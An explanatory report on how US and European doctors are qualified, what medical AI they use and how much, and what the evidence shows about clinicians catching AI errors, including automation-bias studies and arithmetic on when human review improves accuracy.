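# Training and Credentialing Clinicians to Oversee Medical AI

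## How doctors are qualified and what AI they now use

Medical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, drafting a note or answering a question about treatment. In most current uses, a clinician still judges what the software produces and decides whether to accept, change or reject it. This task is called AI oversight, and medical associations want doctors to keep it. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a framework in which the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, insists that doctors remain central to patient care.

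In the United States, several organisations, rather than a single body, make sure that a doctor is fit for a task like this. Each checks a different thing at a different point in a doctor's career, and a doctor has usually spent a decade or more in the system before practising without supervision.

### From medical school to hospital practice

The first check falls on the school. Accreditation is an outside body's approval of a school, residency programme or hospital against standards which that body sets. For schools that award the MD degree the body is the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME). The AMA and the Association of American Medical Colleges sponsor it jointly, and most of its 21 members are medical professionals, according to UIC, the University of Illinois Chicago. As LCME's *For Students* describes the process, a school studies itself for 18 to 24 months, and then a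 team of educators and practitioners from elsewhere visits for three days. The LCME gives the interval as eight years, although UIC Today's *University of Illinois College of Medicine earns continued full nine-year accreditation* reports a longer cycle for that school after a vote in October 2026. A school cannot treat the visit as a formality: students at an MD school without accreditation cannot sit the national licensing examination, and most states will not license them. (Osteopathic schools, which award the DO degree, have their own accreditor and their own examination.)

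That examination is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which the Federation of State Medical Boards runs with the National Board of Medical Examiners. It has three parts, called Steps. According to the American Medical Association's *What is the USMLE®?*, Step 1 covers basic science, Step 2 covers the clinical knowledge needed to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers the knowledge and decisions needed to treat them independently. The student brochure USMLE (2024) states that all 50 state boards accept the result. According to the USMLE programme, several hundred volunteer teachers and clinicians, with a few members of the public, revise the material every year and remove questions that no longer match practice. The content can therefore change fairly quickly, but doctors who have passed do not sit the examination again, so new material reaches only those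 who have yet to pass.

After medical school, doctors complete a residency, which is three to seven years of paid, supervised work in a specialty. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programmes, sets their requirements and reviews each programme's data every year. The programme's own faculty, rather than the ACGME, assess the residents, usually twice a year. At the end of residency, the programme director attests that the resident can practise without supervision.

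In the United States, state medical boards license doctors to practise. They check the degree, examination results, completion of a minimum residency (often one year, longer in some states) and any disciplinary or criminal record, and they renew the licence every one to three years. The licence legally covers all of medicine, so a psychiatrist's licence does not rule out surgery.

Specialty boards certify doctors in particular fields. Most belong to the American Board of Medical Specialties, which has 24 member boards. Each board examines doctors who have finished residency in its field and continues to assess them afterward. Some specialties use short sets of questions throughout the year, while others use a longer exam given less often. Certification is legally voluntary, but many hospitals and insurers require it.

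Hospitals add two checks of their own. Credentialing verifies a clinician's licence, training, certification and record. Privileging determines which procedures and kinds of care that clinician may perform at that hospital. Olszyk (2024) explains in *Hospital Credentialing for the CMO* that states grant licences, but a licence does not establish competence to do a specific procedure at a specific hospital. Early hospitals asked for little more than the licence and a letter of introduction. The 1965 ruling in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* led hospitals to check more thoroughly by establishing that the hospital itself could be liable. In that case, a college football player had lost his leg after an emergency room doctor set his cast too tightly. Hospitals now typically repeat the checks every two or three years.

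Throughout their careers, doctors also take continuing medical education (CME), the courses and other learning they complete to keep a licence or certificate. State and specialty boards set the number of hours and sometimes the subjects, and a separate council accredits the organisations that teach. CME credits mostly record that a doctor took part, and are much weaker evidence of what the doctor can do afterwards.

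European countries divide the same work differently. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council sets standards for medical schools, approves specialty curricula, keeps the register and issues licences, while the medical royal colleges run most specialty examinations. Every five years the Council also decides whether to renew each doctor's licence, based on yearly appraisals at work, in a process called revalidation. In the European Union, each member state licenses doctors through its own authorities or medical chambers. A 2005 directive sets minimum lengths of training and requires member states to recognise one another's basic qualifications and many specialist ones. Rules on continuing education vary by country, and employers usually decide what a doctor may do in a given hospital.

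### The AI that doctors oversee

Image-reading software is the most established kind of medical AI. It marks or ranks suspicious findings on images such as mammograms, CT scans and retinal photographs, and a radiologist or other specialist confirms or dismisses them. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such software as a medical device, lists more than a thousand AI-enabled products, most of them for radiology.

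Risk predictors use the patient's record instead of an image. A typical one monitors laboratory values and vital signs on a ward and raises an alert when the pattern suggests sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor then has to weigh a probability, often without a stated reason for it. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes newer, much broader models, trained on tens of millions of health records, that forecast diagnoses without separate training for each disease.

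AI scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the visit note. Related tools write discharge instructions, summarise long charts or draft replies to patients' messages. Clinicians have to check what each tool writes, which takes time. Researchers at Columbia University Irving Medical Center studied a tool that drafts replies. Clinicians replied 29.5% faster when they used the drafts, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after the tool was introduced. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* attributes the rise partly to the need to review and possibly correct each draft, which may also have discouraged some clinicians from using the tool.

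Question-answering tools have spread fastest. They use large language models, the technology behind general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the specialised versions search medical journals and guidelines and cite sources in their answers. OpenEvidence is the most widely used. It is free to clinicians who prove their credentials, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, and it makes its money from advertising. Its competitors include UpToDate, an older electronic reference work that now has a chatbot, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. These tools and scribes are already starting to overlap. The Miami Herald reports that Abridge, which makes scribes, is adding support for clinical decisions.

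Agentic AI carries out part of the care itself. In a pilot in Utah, for example, an AI system renews prescriptions. With such systems, the clinician may only review an action after it has been taken, instead of approving a draft beforehand.

In *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026), doctors say that colleagues upload patient information to chatbots their employers have not authorised, sometimes because the product advertises compliance with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A former head of HIPAA enforcement told Ruprecht that no company can properly make that claim for itself. A hospital's list of approved AI is therefore an incomplete record of the AI its doctors oversee.

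### How many clinicians use it

The broadest survey is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which reached 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. ("Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred term for AI.) Its headline figure of 81% needs care. It adds the 72% who had at least one AI use in their practice to another 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The comparable figures for actual use were 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, so the growth is real and most of it is recent. The most common uses were these:

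| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

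These are physicians' own reports. Usage logs provide firmer evidence, though for only one product. In *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues analysed OpenEvidence's records from January 2024 to June 2026. The data covered 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians; the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Together they asked about 271 million questions. Physicians asked 172.1 million of these, according to the news site Arab48.

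Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over those two and a half years. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the average user went from 18 questions a month to 39.5, and that by 2026 about 90% of one month's users came back the next. OpenEvidence claims roughly 650,000 physician users, more than the researchers counted, though the company and the researchers may define a user differently. By either count, more than half of US physicians have at least tried the product. That is well above the 39% in the AMA survey who use research summaries in their practice, but the logs include people who asked only one question in 2024, and they might reasonably answer no to the survey.

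The researchers had a language model sort a sample of 38.8 million questions by purpose, and 33.1% of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, against 13.9% for diagnosis. Yet researchers have mostly tested medical AI on something else. Stanford Medicine cites a review of more than 500 studies in which nearly half used questions in the style of medical examinations and only 5% used data from real patients. In *OpenEvidence*, a commentary for Swiss doctors, Jeannot (2026) concludes that it remains largely unknown how reliable these tools are for choosing a treatment or dose. If so, the clinician's own check matters more for treatment questions, the kind clinicians ask most.

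They also ask many questions outside their own fields. The share of such questions ranged from 35% among cancer and blood specialists to 88% among emergency physicians, with surgeons at about 70%. The emergency figure probably overstates the point, since emergency physicians routinely treat problems from every specialty, but that explanation fits surgeons less well. Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) that a consultation helps most with questions beyond a clinician's specialty, where the clinician is also least able to recognise a wrong answer. References help only if somebody reads them, and a *JAMA* editorial accompanying the study warned, in Jeannot's summary, that a citation does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

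Physicians within ten years of graduation sent 61.8% of the physicians' questions, and residents and fellows, who are still in training, sent 27.2%.

The study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or any effect on patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data, and the *JAMA* journals license their content to the company. These limits cast little doubt on the counts themselves, and growth seems to have continued. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence, l'app usata dai due terzi dei medici* (2026) reports more than 42 million questions in October 2026. It also reports that OpenEvidence left the European Union and the United Kingdom during 2026, citing the EU's AI Act, so the American numbers are a poor guide to European practice.

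### What no step certifies

So doctors started using these tools without anyone qualifying them to do so. Kimberly Lomis, who leads the AMA's work on innovation in medical education, says in *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* (Garvey, 2025) that many residents can operate particular applications but have never learned the fundamentals. She compared them to people who have driven a car around a parking lot but do not yet know the rules of the road. Practising physicians seem to feel they lack training too, since 92% of those in the AMA survey wanted more education and training on AI.

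The system that qualifies doctors was built to certify that they can recall the science, manage a patient and perform an operation. No step in it yet certifies how well they judge an AI system's output. A surgeon's hospital file contains the degree, examination results, board certificate and any malpractice claims, but it does not show how often the surgeon catches an AI system's wrong answers or overrules its right ones.

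## What overseeing an AI output involves

A clinician can accept or reject an AI output in a second, but doing it well takes work beforehand and some afterwards. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes a sequence of decisions: whether to use AI for the question, what to enter, how to interpret the output and whether to act on it. A clinician can go wrong at any step, for example by choosing an unsuitable tool, entering an incomplete patient history or believing a wrong answer because it reads well.

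In WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI*, Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive care physician in Boston, describes a case that went right. A patient on a ventilator tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia, and the team was ready to switch to an antibiotic aimed only at that bacterium. Abdulnour remembered that the patient had had the same symptoms and test result a few months earlier. He suspected that the test was picking up the old infection, although such false positives occur in only about 3% to 4% of patients. He asked the AI tool OpenEvidence, which supported his suspicion and cited sources. He read the whole answer, looked at the references and kept the patient on broad antibiotics. The patient came off the ventilator, and later tests supported the decision. This is one case, and doctors are more likely to tell a radio programme about their successes.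 But Abdulnour consulted the AI only because he already doubted the test result.

### The steps

Overseeing an AI output starts with learning what the tool is for and where it fails, before any patient is involved. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, compare this to pharmacology. Doctors need not know how a chemist makes a drug, but they must know when to prescribe it, when not to, and what harm it can do. They also need to know where an AI system fails because its failures repeat. A model that does badly on one group of patients does badly on that group in every hospital that runs it, whereas the findings a tired radiologist misses are unrelated. Hanhart and Zohar cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk predictor in use at hundreds of US hospitals, which missed 67% of septic patients in an external validation. A doctor who knows that figure will not take the absence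 of an alert as reassurance. Doctors will struggle to find any such figure for many products since, according to Hunton and colleagues, only a fraction of the thousands on the market have gone through rigorous peer review.

When seeing a patient, clinicians should form their own view before they look at the AI's because, as Hanhart and Zohar argue, they otherwise have nothing to weigh its output against. Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that seeing a machine's answer makes people more likely to adopt it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two leading answers scored 17.4 percentage points higher on questions the model had got right, but made no significant gain on questions it had got wrong. Direct exposure to the model's outputs led them to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. This tendency to follow a machine's suggestion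 despite evidence that should raise doubt is called automation bias.

The medical evidence is less clear on whether clinicians should assess a case before seeing the AI's output. Hanhart and Zohar cite a randomised comparison on written cases in which clinicians were about equally accurate whether a language model gave its assessment before or after theirs. Going first may not improve the immediate diagnosis, but it does not seem to worsen it either, and it keeps clinicians in practice at reaching a view unaided. In an emergency, there may be no time for clinicians to go first.

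The clinician also needs to know what information the AI had. Hunton and colleagues contrast chatbots, which work from whatever the clinician types, with tools inside the health record, which gather their own material. A typed summary can omit an important detail, and a full recording of a visit can make that detail hard to find. Some facts appear in neither, such as what the doctor saw or felt during the physical examination. An AI system that had only Abdulnour's positive test would have had little reason to question it. A more basic check with agentic AI is confirming that the system is working on the right patient, which *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the skills every clinician needs.

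The clinician then checks the output itself. For generated text, Cao and colleagues want clinicians to compare the draft with laboratory data, the patient's record and trusted guidelines, looking for invented references, wrong doses and omissions. Omissions are probably the hardest to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Hunton and colleagues add a test of whether the reasoning in the answer supports its conclusion, which clinicians can apply without an outside source.

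Clinicians sometimes have very little to check an AI output against. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study of radiologists in three hospital departments whose AI tools often disagreed with them. In one department, the radiologists investigated the disagreements using chest CT scans, where they could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. In the other two, they accepted or dismissed the output without examining it. They had almost nothing to investigate with when, for example, they were reading a single X-ray of a hand.

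A model's stated confidence is of limited help in judging its output. A confidence score of 0.94 describes how the case ranks against the model's training data, and Hanhart and Zohar warn that the same model can be badly miscalibrated for a type of patient or scanner missing from that data. Language models tend to phrase answers confidently regardless of their internal certainty, and may answer the same question differently the next time.

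### The same result in two clinics

Even a result from a well-tested system needs interpreting, because its meaning depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In 2018 it became the first system that the Food and Drug Administration authorised to read such photographs without a physician's review. In its main trial, according to Hanhart and Zohar, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% (the share of people with the disease whom it flagged) and a specificity of 90.7% (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared). Suppose that two clinics each screen 1,000 people and that both rates hold in each clinic:

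| | Clinic where 20% have the disease | Clinic where 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results | 174 | 17 |
| False positive results | 74 | 91 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 70% | 16% |
| Chance that a negative result is wrong | 3.4% | 0.3% |

A doctor in the first clinic should usually believe a positive result, while a doctor in the second should expect it to be wrong about five times in six. The doctors cannot tell from the output which clinic they are in. They cannot tell from the published figures either, because the trial's organisers deliberately enrolled extra people likely to have the disease.

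### Deciding, recording and reporting

The clinician then accepts, changes or rejects the output, or postpones the decision to gather more data. This takes time and some authority. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, argue that a nominal power to override means little if short staffing, time pressure or screen design makes critical review unrealistic. They give the example of a labour ward, where a midwife who doubts an alert indicating the need for an urgent operation may not have the final word.

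Santangelo and colleagues also want clinicians to document whether they relied on the AI or overrode it, and to report incidents. If a clinician overrides the AI without recording why, the decision is hard to defend in court and the hospital can't learn from it. Reporting matters because most diagnostic models do not learn when a clinician overrules them. Hanhart and Zohar point out that an override corrects one decision but leaves the model unchanged, unless the hospital has built a channel for the objection. If the error was systematic, the next similar patient is exposed to it too.

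### Supervisory reasoning

In *JAMA* on 14 October 2026, Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter called the thinking behind these steps supervisory reasoning. According to a summary of their article by two Athens physicians, *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει την Ιατρική* in Politis, this is the ability to evaluate an AI system's suggestions independently, recognise likely inaccuracies, and decide when to accept a suggestion, modify it or look for more clinical data. It has two parts, calibrated trust and metacognition. Calibrated trust means adjusting how far one trusts the AI to the particular tool, the clinical use and the seriousness of a mistake. Metacognition means noticing how one is reaching a decision, judging whether that process is sound, and changing course if it is not. Burk-Rafel and Wachter want to reduce both uncritical acceptance and unjustified rejection of AI suggestions, and they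 propose changes to medical training to achieve this.

Hanhart and Zohar object to the phrase "calibrated trust". Under the definition they adopt, trusting a system means relying on it while relaxing one's checks, so a course in calibrated trust would teach doctors to relax the checks it is meant to secure. They would reserve "trust" for the people and institutions behind a system, who can answer for their failures, and use "calibrated reliance" for each output. They concede that this may be partly a dispute about words, but the distinction matters in practice. Regulatory clearance and a good published trial are reasons to trust the developer and the hospital's purchasing committee. Doctors can easily go from that trust to believing the result for a particular patient, though neither clearance nor a trial shows that the result is correct.

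Hanhart and Zohar have a more serious worry about metacognition. They cite a decade of research in which general instruction about bias and reflection did not consistently improve diagnostic accuracy. The exception was a structured exercise in which doctors went through the features of a case for and against the leading diagnosis, and that exercise depends on medical knowledge. If they are right, telling doctors to think critically about AI will achieve little. The useful training would be specific, covering which patients the developers tested the system on and whether the doctor's own patient resembles them.

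*From authoring to editing*, a framework for trainees who use AI scribes, makes self-awareness specific too. It has trainees rate how thoroughly they think they checked a note, then compare that rating with the number of errors they caught. Clinicians rarely get such a comparison in ordinary practice. They usually slow down when something feels wrong, but Hunton and colleagues fear that a fluent answer removes that feeling while the uncertainty remains. Agreement from the software can also remove it, since few people re-examine a diagnosis that the software has just confirmed.

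### When review improves on the AI alone

A reviewer can fail by letting wrong outputs through or by spoiling right ones, and simple arithmetic shows how the two failures trade off. Let *a* be the share of AI outputs that are correct. Let *d* be the error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the clinician notices and corrects, and *f* the wrongful override rate, the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly changes or rejects. The final decision is right when the AI was right and the clinician left it alone, or when the AI was wrong and the clinician fixed it. Together that happens

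*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

of the time. The AI alone is right *a* of the time, so review helps only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*.

A reviewer who catches half of all errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs (*f* = 0.05) can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is 90% accurate, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The reviewer fixes 50 of them and spoils 45 of the 900 correct outputs, which raises accuracy to 90.5%. If the AI is 98% accurate, the same reviewer fixes 10 errors and spoils 49 correct outputs, which lowers accuracy to 94.1%. The reviewer breaks even when the AI's accuracy is *d*/(*d* + *f*), or about 91%. The next table adds a second reviewer who also catches half of the errors but wrongly overrides only 1% of correct outputs.

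| AI alone | With review, *f* = 5% | With review, *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 98.0% |

The wrongful override rate matters more as the AI improves. If the AI were 98% accurate, even a reviewer who caught every error would do net harm by overriding slightly more than 2% of the correct outputs.

Former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and their co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct it will probably make care worse (Khosla Ventures, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the opening of their August 2026 *JAMA* article). Emanuel expects doctors to make mistakes mainly by overruling the AI (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

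*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives an example of what Emanuel means. Participants were only 76% accurate at telling lies from truthful statements, even with help from a model that was 90% accurate. By the formula, they must have overridden between 16% and 27% of the model's correct verdicts, depending on how many of its errors they caught. However, people are known to be bad at detecting lies, and doctors may know better when to defer.

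The general claim also has a counterexample. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people and an AI system judged whether statements were factually accurate, and the people did worse overall. But when human ratings were used only where the AI's confidence was low, people were right on 71.3% of those items, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and the combination scored 89.3% overall, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Weaker judges can therefore improve a stronger judge's results if they step in at the right places.

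"Right" in the formula means matching a reference standard, such as an expert panel's diagnosis. The physician Sumant Ranji objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that much of the evidence for AI's superiority measures steps in care rather than what happens to patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI system improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

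### What the formula assumes

The formula counts every detected error as correctly fixed, but a doctor may notice that a suggested dose is wrong and replace it with another wrong dose. If the first reviewer above correctly fixed only 80% of the errors noticed, review would lower a 90% accurate AI to 89.5%. Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). If they had overridden the AI whenever they disagreed, and had always replaced its wrong ratings with correct ones when they did, review would have improved accuracy only if the AI was less than about 81% accurate.

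It also treats *d* and *f* as fixed while the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) draws on research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who catches half of a mediocre system's errors may therefore catch a smaller share of an excellent system's. The wrongful override rate might fall too, as clinicians come to trust the system, so which effect is larger has to be measured.

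The assumption that matters most in medicine is that all mistakes cost the same. Let *M* be the average harm when an AI error stands and *W* the average harm when a clinician overrides a correct output. Review then reduces harm if

(1 − *a*)*dM* > *afW*.

With the 98% accurate AI and the first reviewer, this holds once a missed error does at least 4.9 times the harm of a wrongful override. That is quite plausible when the AI declares a scan clear, because a missed cancer can kill, while a needless second scan costs money and causes a few days of anxiety. It is much less plausible when the AI correctly recommends urgent treatment and the clinician cancels it. The same reviewer, with the same *d* and *f*, could therefore do good in one task and harm in the other. Reviewers may also be better at catching larger errors. The *EduPanel* experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points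 off and 55% of those that were four points off. If the more harmful medical errors are also easier to notice, the overall detection rate understates the reviewer's value, but a wrong decimal point in a dose can be both lethal and easy to miss.

Checking also takes time away from other patients. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with AI reviewers in which a full check took 27 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours. Checking everything therefore saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5% (27/600 minutes). For a checker who finds only half the errors, that threshold doubles to 9%. When the reviewers were told that the error rate was 3% and it was really 30%, they looked up about seven fewer items per draft. The reviewers were language models, and people may behave differently, but a clinician misinformed about a tool's error rate has no better basis for deciding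 how carefully to check.

### Before, after or by sample

So far the clinician has looked at every output before it took effect, as a radiologist does with a marked mammogram. Cao and colleagues call this keeping a human "in the loop". Only this arrangement can stop a particular error from reaching a patient, but it is also the most expensive. Even when review improves, a higher volume of cases can increase the total number of harmful errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

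A clinician can instead review outputs afterwards, which suits agentic AI and is part of the Utah prescribing pilot. By then the reviewer may know how the patient fared, which makes some errors easier to see. But the patient may already have taken the drug, so later review works best for reversible actions. A clinician who is "on the loop", in Cao and colleagues' terms, watches the system as it works within set limits and steps in when it reaches one.

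Reviewing a sample of outputs takes even less work, but it only estimates how often the system is wrong and leaves most individual errors in place. Finding no errors in a small sample does not prove that the system is safe. A random sample of 50 outputs from a 98% accurate system has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and a reviewer who notices half of all errors will find none about 60% of the time.

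Institutions can combine several methods of oversight. For trainees who use AI, *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes discussion of outputs with a supervisor, periodic checks of the trainee's AI logs, audits across each year's intake, and an emergency procedure for harmful recommendations.

Another alternative to sampling outputs at random is to send clinicians only the cases in which the AI's confidence is low. This method worked in *Human-AI Complementarity*, and it prevents clinicians from wrongly overriding correct, confident outputs. However, a model can be confidently wrong about a kind of patient it was never trained on, and no clinician would see those cases. The cases clinicians did see would be hard. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people copied the model's wrong answers on questions selected for low confidence, which is a reason to hide the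 AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own.

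## How well clinicians catch AI errors, and how AI use changes their skills

Few trials have measured both how many of an AI system's errors clinicians catch and how many of its correct outputs they wrongly override. Most have only compared how well clinicians do with and without an AI system.

In the best-known trial of this kind, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the physicians could use their normal resources, such as UpToDate or Google, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next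 steps, without knowing which group the physician was in.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons why the physicians gained so little from a tool that outscored them. According to Sánchez's review of such studies, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the physicians may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for complete lists of findings, which a language model can produce easily but a physician with about nine minutes per case may cut short. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore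 does not mean that it diagnosed 92% of the patients correctly.

Later trials have found somewhat more favorable results for physicians working with AI. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points to stronger benefits where physicians also had AI training or worked with the model in a structured way.

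These trials cannot show how often doctors catch AI errors, because they do not separate cases the model got right from cases it got wrong. Researchers measure this by planting errors in the AI's advice. The results of such experiments should also stay relevant longer than Goh's, because they measure how doctors respond to bad advice, regardless of how rarely newer models give it.

### Deliberately wrong advice

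*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

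Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group still received sound advice on half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the second group chose the right diagnosis in only about 54% to 62% of the cases with wrong advice, depending on whether the calculation uses the adjusted or the raw difference. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a sister publication of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians who read the wrong advice therefore probably did even worse.

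Since every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the second group missing out on useful AI help rather than being harmed by the AI.

Experiments that include a group without AI find that wrong AI advice can do harm. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students answered 25 examination questions. One group had no AI, another had sound explanations from a language model, and a third had authoritative but wrong explanations. Students given wrong explanations were much less accurate than those without AI, while students given sound ones were no more accurate. Confidence rose in both AI groups, and the misled students tended to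 be confident whether or not they were right.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result for 223 health professionals in a simulation. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but incorrect advice again lowered their accuracy below what they achieved alone.

In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation with a traffic-light signal. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

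The rating averaged scores from three other language models, so the physicians may have deferred to a panel of models instead of to one. A panel helps when the models disagree, but not when they share an error. Planted errors are probably the easiest kind for other models to spot, because they come from researchers and not from gaps in training data that the models share. The method may work less well on mistakes a model makes on its own.

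### Who follows wrong advice

The clearest figures by experience level come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

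| Radiologist's experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Overall, for the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The error detection rate is the share of cases graded correctly despite a wrong suggestion. Even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. The overall figures follow from the other two columns. The suggestions were right in 70% of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists were less accurate than that overall, and very experienced ones roughly matched it.

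Some of that loss has little to do with AI, because competent radiologists often differ by a grade and the experiment counted any such difference from a correct AI suggestion as a wrong override. The AI was also wrong far more often than products on the market, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often radiologists miss AI errors at work, though it is good evidence that experience helps.

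*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation of breast imaging decisions, residents further along in training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the size of the effect is uncertain because the study included only 20 residents. The finding about non-specialists is more worrying because physicians often ask OpenEvidence about matters outside their own fields.

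Students do poorly at spotting AI errors. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students failed to identify a language model's wrong answers. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year students rank the possible diagnoses for a case before and after they could use a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the weakest students gained most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that they knew the AI had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better.

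Doctors may be no more gullible about AI than about human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and the label made little difference to how far their accuracy fell. If so, part of the problem is older than AI, since residents also defer to confident consultants.

### Which errors get through

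How well people catch AI errors depends on the task as well as the person. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. Explaining the algorithm's decision does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

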